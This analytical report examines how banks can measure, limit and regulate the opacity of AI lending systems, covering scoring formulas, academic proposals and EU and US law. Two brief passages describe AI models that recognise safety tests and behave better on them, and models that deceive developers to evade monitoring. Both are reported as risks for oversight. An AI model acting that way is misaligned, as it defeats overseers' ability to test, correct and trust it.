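A profile shows what needs fixing. B and C have the same plain average of 45, but C needs better records and B needs work everywhere. If C's vendor improved its logs but made its scorecard much more complicated, the average might stay the same, and the bank could not tell from it that anything had changed. The OECD lists this among the drawbacks of composites, which may "disguise serious failings in some dimensions".

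A profile also avoids trade-offs that nobody would accept openly. In the woman's dispute, for example, a simple scorecard can't make up for a missing payslip. Letting a strength offset a weakness makes more sense when the bank is only deciding which of 50 systems to inspect first, because a rough total is good enough for that and a mistake does little harm.

Another objection to a single score is that it can look more precise than the evidence allows. The OECD quotes the complaint that official statisticians may see their work disappear behind "a single number of dubious significance". Mushkani's index, for example, gives OpenAI 0.32 out of 1, based on the roughly 40% of indicators for which there was evidence. If the gaps were spread evenly over the index's four subjects, the full score could be anywhere from 0.13, with every missing answer counted as a failure, to 0.73, with every one counted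 as a success.

Mushkani proposes publishing the whole range. This answers the objection about precision better than it answers the one about trade-offs, since a range can also come from an average. Kim and colleagues themselves describe relying on a single number as a common pitfall in measuring power, and propose building their index from several dimensions.

Supporters of scores can fairly reply that a profile doesn't settle whether a system is acceptable, so somebody has to combine the measurements anyway, perhaps without saying how and differently each time. A vendor can also advertise whichever dimension flatters it, such as System A's records or System C's readable model. Unless it comes with a rule for what is acceptable, a profile is therefore more useful for deciding what to repair than for deciding what to permit.

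### A separate limit for every measurement

Nian and colleagues supply such a rule. They call an agent's run auditable only if it meets a threshold vector, a separate limit for each of seven measurements. Action coverage, record fidelity, lifecycle coverage, policy decidability, attribution completeness and integrity strength must each reach a minimum, and the total size of the gaps must stay below a maximum. The result is a yes or no, as with a capped score, but a strong result on one measurement cannot make up for a weak one on another. The rule also works with ordinal scales, because it only compares each level with a limit.

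The incomplete log from the earlier example had 100% action coverage, 98% record fidelity, 100% lifecycle coverage, 80% attribution completeness and 40% policy decidability. The average is 83.6%, so a bank that required an average of 80% would accept the log, while one that required 90% on each measure would reject it. The second bank would also know to check attribution and decidability, where it would find the missing approver field.

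A structured profile still requires value judgements. Nian and colleagues let each institution set the seven limits, so a bank has to argue about limits instead of weights. It also has to decide what to measure. None of the seven limits covers how long an auditor takes to detect a violation or what it costs to verify the log, so a log could pass even if checking it took months. Once a bank meets every limit, it gets no credit for doing better.

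Bank regulation offers some evidence that several limits can work better than one. *The more the merrier* (Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues, 2021) tested combinations of limits on banks from before the financial crisis. The main test covered 76 large banks and flagged any bank that missed a limit on its leverage ratio, its risk-weighted ratio or its stable funding ratio, which compares a bank's stable funding with the maturity of its assets. The paper looked for the limits that would have raised the fewest false alarms while catching a given share of the banks that later collapsed.

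To catch up to 80% of the collapses, the leverage ratio alone did as well as all three limits together. Above 80%, the combination did best. It also allowed each limit to be looser, as Buckmann and colleagues show for a target of 85%:

| Measure | Minimum if used alone | Minimum in the combination |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage ratio | 5.00% | 4.15% |
| Risk-weighted ratio | 9.04% | 5.52% |
| Stable funding ratio | 109% | 76% |

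Several limits may also be harder to game than one. The risk-weighted ratio, which regulators had relied on before the crisis, was the worst predictor of the three. In North America, where regulators had also limited leverage, the risk-weighted ratio predicted better than the leverage ratio. Buckmann and colleagues think this may be an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target, though they note that the regions also differed in other ways. A vendor judged only on record fidelity could fill every field with worthless text. That would be harder if an auditor also had to decide real rules from the record.

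The comparison is imperfect because Buckmann and colleagues knew which banks had collapsed and could tune the limits to fit. Nobody has a similar list of institutions that proved unable to retrace their decisions, so for now a bank has to choose its opacity limits largely by judgement.

The main cost of a threshold vector is that one bad measurement fails the whole system. Sometimes that is the purpose, but measurements can also be wrong. Suppose a good system has a 5% chance of failing each of the seven measurements by accident, and the accidents are independent. The chance that it fails at least one is:

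1 − 0.95⁷ ≈ 30%

To bring this down to 5%, the bank would have to set each limit loosely enough that a good system fails it by accident only about 0.7% of the time. The problem would be smaller if these accidental failures tended to happen together. For example, a storage fault that damages the whole log makes several measurements fail at the same time, but the system still fails only once.

The bank could instead allow one retest of any failed measurement, as long as it announces this before the first test. A good system would then fail a given measurement by accident only 0.25% of the time, and at least one of the seven about 1.7% of the time. But the retest would also make it easier for a bad system to pass a measurement it should fail, raising a 20% chance, for example, to 36%.

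## Setting a limit on opacity

A bank that has chosen how to combine its measurements still has to decide how much opacity is too much. García-Maceiras offers a detailed answer in *Tolerance for Opacity*, which AEPROSER submitted with its response. This conceptual working paper about banking contains no data, so its formulas are proposals about how to reason.

### The most opacity a bank can carry

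García-Maceiras defines tolerance for opacity as the maximum total opacity an institution can have and still retrace its decisions under formal scrutiny by, for example, a supervisor or court. He doesn't ask banks to eliminate opacity or avoid complex models. A bank with detailed logs, skilled validators and clear responsibilities can retrace the decisions of a complicated system, so it can tolerate more opacity than a bank that lacks these.

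He expects this compensation to run out. At first, extra opacity only makes retracing more laborious. Past some point, a small further increase leaves many decisions impossible to retrace, and he wants the limit to stop the bank before it gets there. His condition is:

capacity ≥ opacity × criticality

Capacity is the bank's ability to retrace decisions. Opacity combines model, process and responsibility opacity. Criticality is how much the system's job matters, for instance to the bank's capital or to customers who may sue. A program that helps to refuse loans would have a much higher criticality than one that sorts routine mail.

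The condition produces three zones:

- In the stable zone, capacity comfortably exceeds what the system demands. Staff can retrace decisions in a reasonable time and give a supervisor coherent answers.
- In the fragile zone, the margin is narrow. Retracing takes longer and depends on a few specialists, old model versions are hard to find, and supervisors have to come back with further questions. The bank may still be complying with every rule.
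- In the impaired zone, opacity exceeds the limit. The bank cannot reliably retrace particular decisions or establish who answers for them.

García-Maceiras gives no figures for the boundaries. He also tried a version with four quadrants, one of which covered simple systems whose decisions nobody can retrace. He associated that quadrant with administrative negligence. The bank that lost its old table of scorecard points would belong there. He preferred a map without sharp divisions because opacity and the decline of record-keeping both develop gradually.

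If a reconstruction test goes badly, the bank deducts points from its capacity. The most critical functions also have a limit on opacity that applies however much capacity the bank has.

Suppose the bank rates its capacity at 60, the opacity of its loan system at 40 and the system's criticality at 1.2 (all figures here are invented). A reconstruction test then shows that staff cannot open part of the archive, so the bank deducts 15 points.

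| | Capacity | Opacity × criticality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 60 | 40 × 1.2 = 48 | pass |
| After the test | 60 − 15 = 45 | 40 × 1.2 = 48 | fail |

To pass again, the bank has to regain three points of capacity or cut its opacity to 37.5. If it had also set a ceiling of 35 for systems that refuse loans, this one would fail even with a capacity of 100. García-Maceiras justifies the ceiling by saying that "some functions are too critical to be governed by compensatory logic alone". He does not say which functions these are or how high the ceiling should be.

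### Problems with the formula

The limit applies to total opacity, yet García-Maceiras does not want banks to calculate a total. He asks them to assess the three kinds of opacity separately and keep the results as a profile, and he warns that a single score can create "apparent precision masking structural fragility". He leaves open how to get the total that the formula needs from this profile. He says only that moderate opacity of all three kinds may be worse than high opacity of one. A plain average would not reflect this, since a system rated 40, 40 and 40 and one rated 90, 15 and 15 both average 40. Using the highest rating would rank the second system as worse, the opposite of what he suggests.

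Good logging and version control also count twice, because they lower process opacity and raise capacity. Suppose the bank's total of 40 is the average of 60 for model opacity, 40 for process opacity and 20 for responsibility opacity. It passes by 60 − 48 = 12 points. If better logging cuts process opacity by 30 points and raises capacity by 15, the average falls to 30 and the bank passes by 75 − 36 = 39 points, a gain of 27. Reducing model opacity by 30 points instead would gain only 12.

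Logging may deserve to be counted twice, but García-Maceiras doesn't argue that it does. Clear responsibilities and access to a vendor's components also appear on both sides of the formula, and a poor log could count against a system a third time if it makes a reconstruction test fail. A bank could avoid this by counting as opacity only what makes a decision hard to retrace, such as a complex model or a long chain of companies, and as capacity everything that helps to retrace it.

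A harder problem is that opacity and capacity have no common unit. Suppose assessors grade both on a five-step scale, and the bank is on the second step for opacity and the third for capacity. If they number the steps 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, they get the figures in the example, and the bank fails by 45 to 48 after the deduction. Numbering the steps 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 would be just as reasonable. Opacity would then be 25 and capacity 50, and the bank would pass by 35 to 30 after the same deduction, although nothing about it had changed.

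Staff hours would provide a common unit. If it takes 30 hours to retrace a refusal, and the bank's investigators have 40 hours for each dispute before the deadline, the bank can cope. But if nobody recorded an approver's name, no number of hours will recover it, so the bank would also need a limit on the share of decisions it cannot retrace at all. The absolute ceiling doesn't have this problem with units, because it compares opacity only with a fixed level of opacity.

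García-Maceiras anticipates the objection that his definition of tolerable opacity is circular, since he describes opacity as a loss of the ability to retrace decisions and tolerable opacity as the amount that leaves this ability intact. He replies that the ability belongs to the organisation, which can strengthen or weaken it without changing how opaque its systems are. Hiring two more investigators, for example, raises capacity without changing the model. But his reply doesn't hold for logs, because he counts them as part of both the organisation's ability and the systems' opacity.

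The reconstruction test is a better answer to the complaint because it measures the ability directly. García-Maceiras himself says that if a realistic reconstruction fails, the bank has exceeded its tolerance, regardless of its formal indicators. The formula therefore has a smaller role, but it may help a bank that has no decisions to test yet, such as one comparing vendors.

He also replies to the charge of false precision, writing that the formulas are illustrations without universal coefficients and that he prefers broad bands to exact figures. This is fair, but it means the formula can't settle a close case such as 45 against 48. It still supports the rule that a bank should improve its ability to retrace decisions before it adopts a more opaque system or gives an existing one a more important job. That rule is sensible even without the arithmetic. The claim that retracing deteriorates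 abruptly beyond some point, however, is factual, and a bank could investigate it by repeating the reconstruction test as its systems become more complex.

### Replacing a complex model or working around it

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that institutions should use models that people can read directly. She argues that a separate explanation can't match a complex model everywhere, because if it did, the institution could use the explanation and discard the model. She proposes that institutions not use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well.

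Under this rule, the bank would have to try scorecards and small decision trees on its own applicants and drop the vendor's model if one of them did as well. The woman and the officer could then check her score by hand, but the rule would not have protected her from the misleading payslip. The rule is also hard to apply to the agent, because nobody has a readable model that can go through an applicant's documents and draft a letter. The bank could limit the agent to collecting documents and have a person enter the income.

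Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, disputes Rudin's low opinion of explanations made after the fact. Oh points out that human experts often rationalise their judgements afterwards and still perform reliably, and argues that scientists can learn from such explanations of a model if they check them against empirical evidence. A chemist can test whether a molecule behaves as the explanation predicts. Checking is harder for a bank, which never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

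*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) is closer to Rudin. It argues that explaining a model after training rests on a flawed premise, partly because the underlying notion of interpretability is so poorly defined. But Rudin's rule also needs a clear notion of interpretability, and it must specify who has to be able to read the model.

Herrera and Calderón (2025), in *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw*, accept that some useful models will remain opaque. They propose a framework called LoBOX with three stages:

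1. Reduce avoidable opacity, such as confusing letters and missing documentation.
2. Bound the opacity that remains, by using explanation tools and defining when the institution may rely on the model.
3. Delegate trust to oversight, so that people rely on audits, appeals and human review where they cannot understand the model.

Complaints, audits or failures can send a system back to an earlier stage. In one of the paper's scenarios, a group of banks uses a deep learning model to approve loans. Explanation tools give inconsistent accounts of similar applications, and the banks disproportionately refuse marginalised applicants. In response, the regulator makes the banks publish differences in approval rates. It also requires an ethics board, an ombudsperson who hears appeals, regular audits with artificial data, and a new certification before any restricted model update.

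Under LoBOX, the woman would get a clearer letter and someone to hear her appeal, and the bank might keep its complex model. The ombudsperson would need the payslip and the approver's name, but LoBOX sets no minimum for what the bank must be able to retrace. It calls for a redesign when reviews keep finding unfairness or decisions that nobody can explain, but doesn't specify how many are too many. Herrera and Calderón describe the framework as a conceptual proposal that nobody has fully implemented.

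In a successor paper, *From Apophatic Interpretability to Accountable Explainability*, Herrera, Gama and colleagues (2026) add something closer to a limit. They want institutions to acknowledge what nobody can justifiably claim to know about a complex model, and to keep their explanations within those bounds. Alongside monitoring and audits, they call for "refusal conditions". In the loan case, such a condition might forbid the agent to draft a rejection when two payslips differ by more than 20%. That would probably have stopped the woman's case at the right moment, because her pay during unpaid leave must have differed sharply from her normal pay. The bank could apply a rule like this without measuring total opacity, but it would have to anticipate the problem.

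### When the bank has to disclose more

Cofone and Strandburg propose a trigger that depends on the mistakes a system makes. They regard lenders and other decision-makers as agents of the public, whose interests can differ from the public's. A bank loses money when a borrower defaults, but when it wrongly refuses a creditworthy applicant, the applicant bears much of the harm. The bank may therefore put too little effort into avoiding wrong refusals, and secrecy helps it hide this.

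Under Cofone and Strandburg's test, an institution first discloses its error profile, meaning how often it wrongly approves and wrongly refuses people, overall and in each group. Large differences between groups, or many more errors of one kind than the other, create a presumption in favour of further disclosure. The institution can rebut it by justifying the pattern. Otherwise it must reveal more, perhaps in stages and only to certain audiences. Cofone and Strandburg want the breakdown by group because an average can hide differences between groups. They give the example of a system with an overall error rate of 10% that is right about 97% of one group and only 65% of another.

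Suppose reviewers carefully reassess 200 of the bank's refusals of women and 200 of its refusals of men. They conclude that the bank should have approved 48 of the women (24%) and 20 of the men (10%). The bank would then have to explain the gap. If women take unpaid leave more often, the agent's use of the most recent payslip might explain it. The woman would then learn that her refusal was part of a pattern.

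The bank might object that applicants would game the system if they knew how it worked. Cofone and Strandburg reply that a disclosure creates a serious risk of this only if four things are true:

- The system relies on imperfect stand-ins for what the bank really wants to know.
- The disclosure concerns something that applicants can change.
- Changing it is cheap enough to be worthwhile.
- The change improves the applicant's result without making her a better borrower or correcting a mistake about her.

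An applicant who pays off a debt after learning that debts count against her is not gaming the system. But an applicant who learns that the agent reads only the latest payslip could game it by applying just after a bonus. So the bank might have a reason to keep the payslip rule from the public, but not from a court. Publishing its error rates would not expose the rule or the vendor's design.

The test is an incomplete limit on opacity. Cofone and Strandburg leave it to experts and politicians to decide which error rates are acceptable in a given field. The bank also can't observe whether refused applicants would have repaid, so the error profile depends on the reviewers' judgement of the records. If the bank kept no payslips, the reviewers could not reassess anybody. A bank with an excellent error profile could also keep most of its secrets under this test, even if it could not retrace how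 it decided to refuse the woman.

Disclosure may not be enough. Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that it works less well as AI systems become more capable than the people who oversee them. Rost distinguishes six forms of opacity. The loan examples in the last column are not from the paper.

| Form | Source | Does disclosure solve it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
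| Proprietary | A company keeps understandable information secret | Yes | The vendor withholds its scoring formula |
| Complexity | There is too much to review | Partly | Six validators have to check 400 models |
| Regulatory | Technical standards change the meaning of legal terms | Partly | A standard reduces "human oversight" to a click |
| Epistemic | No method can verify the point at issue | No | Tests can't prove that the agent never follows a colleague's note |
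| Adversarial | The system detects tests and adapts to them | No | The agent behaves better on files it recognises as tests |
| Self-referential | An institution sets, runs and interprets its own checks | No | The bank decides whether it has met its own limit |

Rost developed the list by rating six arrangements for overseeing AI. They range from COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, to AI developers' voluntary safety commitments, which no outside body can enforce. COMPAS does little better than untrained volunteers, and anyone with statistical training could assess it if its owner disclosed the method. Rost also cites research in which advanced models detected safety tests with nearly 80% accuracy.

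The evidence for the overall pattern is thin. Rost made all the ratings alone, chose only six cases and left out financial regulation. The developers' commitments cover the most capable systems but are also the weakest arrangement in the sample, so the failures may come from the lack of enforcement rather than from the models' abilities. Rost acknowledges this and offers the pattern as a hypothesis.

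In the loan case, Rost's argument would lead to different remedies for the scoring model and the agent. A court could order the vendor to open the scoring model to an expert. For the agent, the bank should not rely only on the other company's disclosures or on tests the agent might recognise. The bank could, for instance, hide test files among ordinary applications. The argument matters less for retracing one past refusal. If a separate program logged which payslip the agent opened, the log is useful even if the agent behaves differently during tests, but disclosure is weaker evidence of what the agent will do next year.

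The self-referential form is a more immediate problem because it could arise even with a paper scorecard. A bank that chooses its own limit, tests itself and interprets the result can ensure that it passes. García-Maceiras tries to prevent this by letting supervisors and courts review the limit.

### How separate limits can fail together

Even limits that banks set honestly can fail if each bank sets its own. *Systemic Opacity Risk* (2026), another conceptual paper by García-Maceiras, considers many banks having to retrace decisions at the same time. Together they may be unable to do so, even if each is within its own tolerance. The danger grows as more decisions depend on AI and as the banks' systems become more similar, for example because they share a vendor, a data source or a cloud provider.

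Suppose ten banks buy their scoring model from one vendor, and only the vendor's four investigators can retrace its scores. Each investigator handles five cases a week, so the team handles 20. Each bank runs a ten-case reconstruction test, and no two banks test in the same month. The team finishes each test within five working days, and all ten banks pass.

Now suppose each bank occasionally has a bad week with ten disputes. If this happens to each bank one week in ten, independently of the others, the team can usually cope, because it can serve two banks at once. The chance that three or more banks have a bad week together is:

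1 − (0.9¹⁰ + 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ + 45 × 0.1² × 0.9⁸) ≈ 7%

But if a newspaper reports a fault in the shared model, all ten banks may have their bad week at the same time. The investigators then need five weeks to handle 100 cases, so they miss the five-day deadline for 80 applicants. This happens even though no bank's records have deteriorated, because each bank had counted the same four investigators as part of its own capacity.

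Sharing a vendor can also help, because if one fault caused all the disputes, investigators may need to diagnose it only once. They would still have to check how it affected each applicant, and each bank would have to find its own payslips and approvers. A bank that keeps the model file and trains its own staff to use it depends much less on the vendor's team.

No bank can discover this problem by testing only itself. Supervisors could have all ten banks retrace decisions in the same week, and each bank could count only the investigators' time that its contract guarantees. *Systemic Opacity Risk* proposes no measurements or immediate regulation, though García-Maceiras suggests that supervisors would need to map shared providers, models, data and governance practices. He adds that common standards may make matters worse. If every bank keeps the same records in the same way, they may all lack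 the same field. But common standards also make it easier for investigators to move from one bank's files to another's, so supervisors might do best to standardise a minimum and let banks differ beyond it.

### Who sets the limit, and what happens on breach

None of these proposals includes a figure, so a bank has to choose its own limit by comparing the consequences. Suppose it refuses 12,000 applicants a year and one in 50 disputes the decision, so it faces 240 disputes. If the bank cannot retrace 5% of refusals, it will be unable to answer about 12 disputes a year. At 1%, it will be unable to answer two or three. But to show that its failure rate is below 1%, it would need to reconstruct about 300 refusals without a failure, instead of the 59 needed for 5%. At ten hours each, that is 3,000 hours of work instead of 590.

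The bank's board can decide whether the stricter limit is worth the extra work. If most failures have the same cause, such as a missing approver's name, fixing the cause will probably take less work than proving the failures are rare.

A procedure for setting and enforcing the limit could work as follows:

1. **The board sets the limits.** It takes advice from model validators, auditors, lawyers and the staff who handle complaints. The managers who run the loan system give evidence but do not decide. A supervisor reviews the limits and the reasons for them, so that the bank is not the only judge of its own conduct.
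2. **The board lists what every refusal must have.** The list might include the stored inputs, the model version, the lending rule and a named approver. This turns the absolute ceiling into something that staff can check, because no skill elsewhere can make up for a missing item. In *The HRAIS Chamber*, a further paper in the submission, García-Maceiras similarly proposes that no decision should be valid without a "Reconstruction File".
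3. **Every other measurement gets its own limit and a warning level.** For example, the bank might require 95% confidence that it can retrace at least 95% of refusals, and allow five working days for each. A warning might follow if the average time passes three days, or if more than a tenth of cases depend on one person. These are the signs of the fragile zone.
4. **People outside the loan department gather the evidence.** They run reconstruction tests on a pilot before launch and regularly afterwards, and report the results directly to the board.
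5. **A committee with real power responds to a breach.** García-Maceiras's "Chamber" could block a system, suspend it or order a redesign. A warning might require a plan for repairs within a month. If the bank breaches a limit, the committee stops the system from contributing to refusals, staff decide those cases themselves, and the bank tells its supervisor. Approvals might continue, since few people dispute them.
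6. **The system returns only after it passes again.** The bank repairs the cause and tests a new random sample of decisions made since the repair. The board may not loosen the limit while the breach lasts, and any exception needs a named approver, a reason and an end date.
7. **The bank deals with the decisions it has already made.** It searches for other refusals with the same gap and offers those applicants a new assessment. If it cannot establish who approved the woman's refusal, it offers to assess her again, with a payslip from a month in which she worked.

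## What the law already limits

The law already requires banks to do some of this. The main rules in the European Union and the United States limit opacity indirectly, by requiring institutions to keep records, explain decisions, publish information, or control their use of models they cannot explain. These rules set no numerical limit on opacity, and most of the numbers in them are deadlines, storage periods and company sizes. Canada's assessment does produce a score, but it measures a system's impact rather than its opacity.

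| Duty | Rule | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep records | EU AI Act, Articles 11, 12, 18, 19 and 26 | for credit systems, from 2 December 2027 |
| Keep records | US Regulation B | in force |
| Explain decisions | EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Articles 15 and 22 | in force |
| Explain decisions | EU Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | national laws due to apply from 20 November 2026 |
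| Explain decisions | EU AI Act, Article 86 | since 2 August 2026, but probably without effect until December 2027 |
| Explain decisions | US Regulation B | in force |
| Control opaque models | EU AI Act, Article 13 | for credit systems, from 2 December 2027 |
| Control opaque models | European Central Bank guide to internal models | revised in July 2025 |
| Control opaque models | US guidance on model risk | revised in April 2026, not binding |
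| Publish information | California's SB 53 | in force since 1 January 2026 |
| Publish information | New York's RAISE Act | due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

### Keeping records

The AI Act sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. It distinguishes the provider, who develops a system, from the deployer, who uses it. In the loan case, the vendor is the provider of the scoring model and the bank is the deployer.

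Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to log events automatically. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, it lists what the log must contain, including who verified the result. It has no such list for credit systems, so a credit system's log could omit the name of the officer who approved a refusal and still arguably satisfy Article 12.

Providers and deployers must keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Under *Article 26*, the text of the deployer's duties on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, a deployer such as the bank has to keep only the logs under its control, which may exclude those on the servers of the company that runs the agent. The article also requires banks to keep their logs with the other documents that financial services law requires, so their storage period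 depends on that law.

The provider must also write technical documentation and keep it for ten years after the system goes on the market. The documentation describes the system in general, as a model card does.

None of these duties applies to credit systems yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Much of the rest of the Act began to apply in August as planned, as FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows.

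Even after December 2027, the Act will not cover many high-risk systems. It will cover a system already in use by then only if the design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030. If a vendor sold its scoring model to one bank in 2027, it can sell the same model to another in 2029 without taking on the new duties. A vendor therefore has a reason to avoid changing an old model, and the bank's duty to keep logs could depend on whether retraining counts as a significant change.

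The agent's status is less certain. The Act exempts some systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that only do preparatory work, if the provider documents its reasons. The company behind the agent might argue that gathering documents is preparatory. But the agent chose the payslip that determined the woman's income figure, and the exemption does not cover systems that profile people.

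American law is more specific about lending. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to keep a consumer's application, the recorded information they used to evaluate it, and the notice of their decision for 25 months. It doesn't mention model versions or approvers.

### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

The leading European case on explaining credit decisions began when an Austrian operator refused a €10-a-month phone contract to a customer identified as CK. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, which had found her not creditworthy. She asked for an explanation under Article 15 of the GDPR, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions.

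The information the company gave her was inconsistent with the refusal. Richard de la Tour (2024), in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, his opinion as the Advocate General advising the Court of Justice, recounts that it showed a particularly high rating, while the profile behind the refusal indicated that she could not afford even €10 a month. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had infringed her rights, but the City of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling because it thought she had already received enough information.

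She challenged this in another Viennese court, which asked an expert what the company would have to disclose. The expert said she should get her own data, the mathematical formula and an explanation of every value in it. The company would also have to list the data and results of at least 25 comparable people scored by the same rule at about the same time, so that she could check the explanation. The court then asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR required.

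On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how (*Automated credit assessment*, the Court's 2025 press release on the case). The Court said it may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Merely handing over an algorithm is not enough, because that is neither concise nor intelligible.

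*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the judgment, explains that the Court also rejected a detailed description of every step. The explanation is meant to let people contest a decision. Even a complete formula with hundreds of weights would not have shown CK what to dispute.

In the loan case, an adequate explanation might be that the model used a monthly income of €900 from the March payslip and would have approved the loan at €2,000. The woman would recognize March as her month of unpaid leave. A list of SHAP values might show only that income counted against her. Bauer, Gill and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Explainability*, also think the Court had this kind of "what if" explanation in mind.

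The judgment is relevant to retraceability because of the words "actually applied". If the bank has lost the old model and explains the refusal with the current one, it may describe a procedure it never applied to her. CK's case shows that a company can give an explanation that contradicts its own score. The bank can rule this out only by checking the explanation against the original inputs, model version and result.

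Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that a company making this argument must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. A national law may not exclude access as a general rule whenever a trade secret is at stake, as an Austrian provision did.

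This prevents a company from deciding alone what it keeps secret, but the applicant may still never see the formula. The Viennese court had warned that a person might then be unable to check whether the explanation she was given was accurate. She would have to rely on the authority to check it, and the authority would need the skill and time to do so.

### Whether the officer's approval matters

The GDPR right to an explanation of the logic applies to decisions "based solely on automated processing". In the loan case, an officer approved the letter, so the bank might say that a person made the decision.

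The Court of Justice partly closed this gap in 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. As Richard de la Tour summarises it, producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding on a contract. The bank could argue that the ruling does not apply to it because it runs the scoring model itself, whereas SCHUFA supplied scores to other companies. But if the officer merely clicked, the refusal was effectively automated.

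The woman's right to an explanation may therefore depend on what happened in the minute between the score and the approval, which the bank's log does not record. She could look for indirect evidence. If officers had accepted 998 of the last 1,000 scores, the bank would struggle to argue that they decided independently.

Article 18 of the revised Consumer Credit Directive, which Bauer and colleagues quote, applies whenever a credit assessment "involves" automated processing, even if a person makes the final decision. Consumers can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, give their own view, and request a review of the decision.

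Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions in which a person relies on a system's output. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* says the deployer must explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". That explanation could be more useful to the woman than an account of the scoring model alone, because the agent's choice of payslip was part of the procedure.

Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. An opinion article published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that this may limit the provision's practical impact. Article 86 formally took effect in August 2026, but it depends on the classification of high-risk systems, which the amendments deferred to December 2027.

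In the United States, Regulation B gives applicants who are refused credit a right to the reasons, whether a person or a program made the decision. The lender must normally notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must either state the specific main reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them within 60 days. The lender can't give failure to reach a qualifying score as the reason.

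The bank could satisfy this rule by giving "insufficient income" as its reason and still mislead the woman, because she would not learn which month the bank had looked at. However, Regulation B requires the bank to keep the payslip that would reveal the mistake.

### Rules on models that nobody can explain

Article 13 is the closest the AI Act comes to directly limiting model opacity. It requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Because the requirement concerns deployers, a bank's system could meet it even if loan applicants can't understand the system. The Act doesn't say how to measure whether a system is transparent enough.

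The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, publishes a guide to the internal models they use to calculate how much capital they need. The 2025 revision added machine learning. The ECB expects such models to be adequately explainable and to perform well enough to justify their complexity, so a bank is expected to show what it gains from a model that is harder to follow. Rudin proposed much the same, but with a presumption in favour of readable models that the guide doesn't include.

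*Managing explanations* (2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute, which advises bank supervisors, warns that strict explainability requirements could keep useful models out of banks. It suggests that supervisors could accept better-performing models that nobody can fully explain if the bank adds safeguards, such as closer monitoring and human oversight. For capital calculations, supervisors could restrict such models to certain kinds of risk or impose an output floor.

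An output floor limits how far a bank can lower its capital requirement by using its own model. If a standard formula requires €100 million of capital and the bank's model produces a figure of €60 million, the bank would need €72.5 million under the 72.5% floor in the international Basel rules. The supervisor can enforce this without understanding the model. A similar limit would not help a refused applicant, because the harm to her comes from a single decision, not from the bank's total capital.

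American regulators have loosened their guidance on how banks manage models. On 17 April 2026, they replaced SR 11-7, in place since 2011, with guidance meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) says supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices and violations of law. The regulators also withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

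The new guidance suggests that banks can use interpretability measures, or comparisons with other models, when evaluating the theory behind a model is impractical. It does not say what result would be good enough. It also calls for banks to validate models they buy, even if the vendor withholds the code.

In the loan case, the guidance would cover the vendor's scoring model but not the agent, which is the hardest part of the bank's process to follow. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves banks to work out suitable controls for themselves. KPMG (2026) reports that the regulators plan to ask for information on these systems.

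The Financial Stability Board's draft sound practices of 2026 cover AI in finance more broadly, and the board's consultation sought views on whether they deal adequately with generative and agentic systems. In its response, AEPROSER recommended focusing less on the type of technology and more on how much opacity an institution can manage. That would prevent the kind of gap that the American guidance leaves. AEPROSER also asked the board to distinguish in its glossary between explainability and the ability to reconstruct a decision. The practices are principles for institutions to follow, so they would not give the woman any rights.

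### What frontier developers must publish

Other laws apply to the companies that develop the most powerful models, which may include the company whose model runs the bank's agent. California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a report when they release a new model.

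Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. One kind of incident directly concerns opacity, when a model deceives its developer to evade the developer's controls or monitoring. The developer must report this deception if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

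SB 53 lets companies remove trade secrets from what they publish, but they must justify the omissions as far as they can and keep the full version for five years. This lets the public see that something is missing and preserves the evidence. New York City's hiring-audit law has no equivalent requirements.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and later amended to be closer to SB 53, gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Neither law would help with the loan dispute, because a wrongly refused loan is not a catastrophic incident.

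### The disputed loan after 14 months

Suppose the bank refused the woman's application in October 2025 and she disputes the refusal in December 2026. If the bank is in the EU, the AI Act's duties on logs and explanations do not help her. The new consumer credit rules also began to apply too late to cover her original application.

Under the GDPR, the bank must give her a copy of the personal data it still holds, normally within a month. That would include the payslip and her score. If the decision counts as automated, the bank must also explain how it used them. If the vendor calls its formula a trade secret, the bank must submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or court.

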